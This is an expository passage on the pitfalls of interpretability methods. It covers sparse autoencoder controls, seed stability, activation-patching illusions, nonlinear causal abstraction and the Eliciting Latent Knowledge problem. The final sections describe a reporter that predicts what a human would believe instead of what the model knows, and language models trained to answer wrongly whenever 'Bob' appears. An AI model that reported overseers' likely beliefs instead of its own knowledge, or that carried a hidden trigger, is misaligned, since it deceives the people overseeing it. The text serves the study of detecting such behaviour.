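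A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accept the results but attribute them partly to the automatic descriptions. A feature that responds to a single word is the easiest kind to describe, so it scores well even if it reveals little about the network. Heap and colleagues' data support this. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while in later layers, features from trained networks responded to a wider range of words.

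Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may find learned structure in trained networks, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained network than in a random one. The result of this control therefore depends on the data, and each new kind of model needs its own comparison. An untrained vision network still passes on colour and brightness, so a feature for "blue sky" would be weak evidence of learning. A feature for the same bird seen from several angles would be harder to explain by colour and brightness alone.

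Another control randomises the SAE instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues fixed some of the SAE's weights at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and concept detection (0.69 versus 0.72), and about the same on targeted edits (0.73 versus 0.72).

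High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found the network's own features. But the version with limited movement isn't fully random, because each direction can turn up to 37° from its starting value (a cosine of at least 0.8). That is enough to learn a substantial part of a feature.

### Repeating the analysis with another seed

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can reveal unstable features, even when automatic descriptions of them score highly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting values. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% reappeared in almost none. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised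 GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the automatic descriptions could still score highly.

Stable features also mattered more, since removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But together the unstable features occupied nearly the same subspace in every run, so they weren't just noise. For example, if a network represents colour in a plane, one SAE may divide the plane into red and blue, and another into orange and purple. The plane is then a more reliable finding than either pair of features.

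Smaller dictionaries are usually more stable across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5% did in a dictionary of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% over five seeds for an SAE with 15 features, compared with about 30% for large SAEs in earlier work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error. Both figures should come with the dictionary size.

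These experiments retrained the SAE but kept the model fixed, so they can't show whether a newly trained model would learn the same thing. Retraining the model takes far more compute, but it's feasible for small world models. For instance, Liu and Chen's velocity edits fully passed in two of three newly trained models.

### Patching that activates an unused path

Patching an activation along a chosen direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction for the task. This happens when the direction combines a part that carries the information but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but normally doesn't carry the information (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

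Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b), where a is 1 if a ball moves right and −1 if it moves left. Later layers use only b, which is 0 for both directions, so the model's output is the same whichever way the ball moves.

A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), copying the left-moving ball's position on that diagonal into the right-moving ball's activation. The sum a + b is 1 for the original activation and −1 for the other, so the patch must lower it by 2. Moving along the diagonal lowers both coordinates by 1:

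(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The value of b is now −1, so the output changes. Replacing the whole activation with (−1, 0) would leave b at 0 and change nothing. The patch converted a difference in a into a difference in b that never occurs in normal use. A researcher who sees only the patch's effect may mistakenly conclude that the diagonal stores the direction of motion and that the model uses it.

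Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a GPT-2 model choosing between "John" and "Mary". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching it in one MLP reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP changed the difference by only 8%, apparently increasing it.

The risk is probably greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect, because combinations like the diagonal do well in such a search. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help. In the example, the edit has a length of 1.4, less than the natural difference of 2 between the two activations.

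Patching the whole activation at the same place is a useful control, but it can't show by itself whether a direction is genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole activation. This could happen if the activation contains two influences that partly cancel, since copying both has less effect than copying one. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that such effects can still be meaningful.

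A more specific check is to split the direction into the part that later weights read and the part they don't, then patch only the first part. In the ball example, the first part is b, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it has no effect and the illusion disappears.

### Maps flexible enough to find any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network decides whether a picture contains more red cubes than blue ones, and the proposed algorithm counts each colour and compares the counts. A researcher looks for the red count in the network's state, replaces it with the red count from another picture, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

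The network may not store the count in one obvious place. The researcher therefore trains a reversible map φ that turns the activation into new coordinates, one of which should be the red count. The researcher changes that coordinate, then uses φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into an ordinary activation. Most studies restrict φ to linear maps, such as rotations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, one can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map φ can then identify each picture from its activations and count the cubes itself. After the swap, φ can output whichever activation leads to the required answer, so the test succeeds even if the network never counts the cubes.

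In an experiment on randomly initialised language models, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on the "John" and "Mary" task. The models couldn't do the task, so the perfect match revealed nothing about how they worked. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so a map's complexity may still be informative. However, Sutter and colleagues argue there is no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

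Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but can miss real structure. In one robot model, for example, a linear probe recovered drag poorly even though drag affected the model's forecasts. A reasonable compromise is to report results for several kinds of map, from linear to highly flexible, on both the trained network and an untrained copy. If a flexible map works equally well on both, its success is not evidence about what the network learned.

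### Eliciting latent knowledge

All these tests need correct labels, which may not exist for the situations that matter most. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks safe.

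A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model may need to represent both the theft and the picture. If it does, its state contains the information that the diamond is gone, and the model uses this information to predict footage that still shows a diamond.

To find out what information the model's state contains, one could train a second network, the reporter, to read the state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers by watching footage. The reporter can learn to give these answers by becoming either a direct translator, which reports what the state contains about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe.

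| Situation | Footage shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond openly stolen | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture in front of camera | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two situations can't distinguish the reporters. If the third appears in the training data with the person's mistaken label, training favours the human simulator. The usual controls don't help much, because what a person would believe is also a real property of the situation. A probe for that belief could outperform the controls that use shuffled labels, raw pixels and an untrained network, and give the same result with a second seed.

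Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several remedies and look for a case in which each would fail:

- People could label the data more carefully, with extra sensors or help from other AI systems. The reporter could then simulate these better-informed people, who might still miss a sophisticated deception.
- Training could penalise complex reporters, since simulating a person seems complicated. But if the model represents the world very differently from people, translating its state could be even more complicated.
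- Training could penalise slow reporters for a similar reason, but translation might take longer than simulation if the model's state is very large.
- Training could require consistent answers to related questions. A person's mistaken beliefs can be consistent too.

These thought experiments show that none of the remedies is guaranteed to work, though not that a real network would learn to simulate people. The worst case still has no generally accepted solution.

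Later experiments with language models are somewhat encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still recovered the right answer, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes, though less reliably. However, the researchers knew the right answers and had added the errors themselves, so this is an easier problem than finding a fact that nobody can check.

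In another proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers would study how the model normally comes to predict a picture of the diamond, then flag cases in which it makes the same prediction for a different reason. This doesn't require translating the model's state. A picture in front of the camera should be flagged, but a harmless change such as a new lamp might be flagged too.

For world models, a simulator allows a direct test because it records where the diamond is. A researcher could train the reporter only on scenes in which the camera correctly shows whether the diamond is there, then test it on scenes with a picture in front of the lens. If the reporter answers that the diamond is still there after it has gone, it hasn't learned to translate the model's state reliably. A correct answer means it has passed the test for this kind of deception, but a subtler kind could still lead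 it to a wrong answer.
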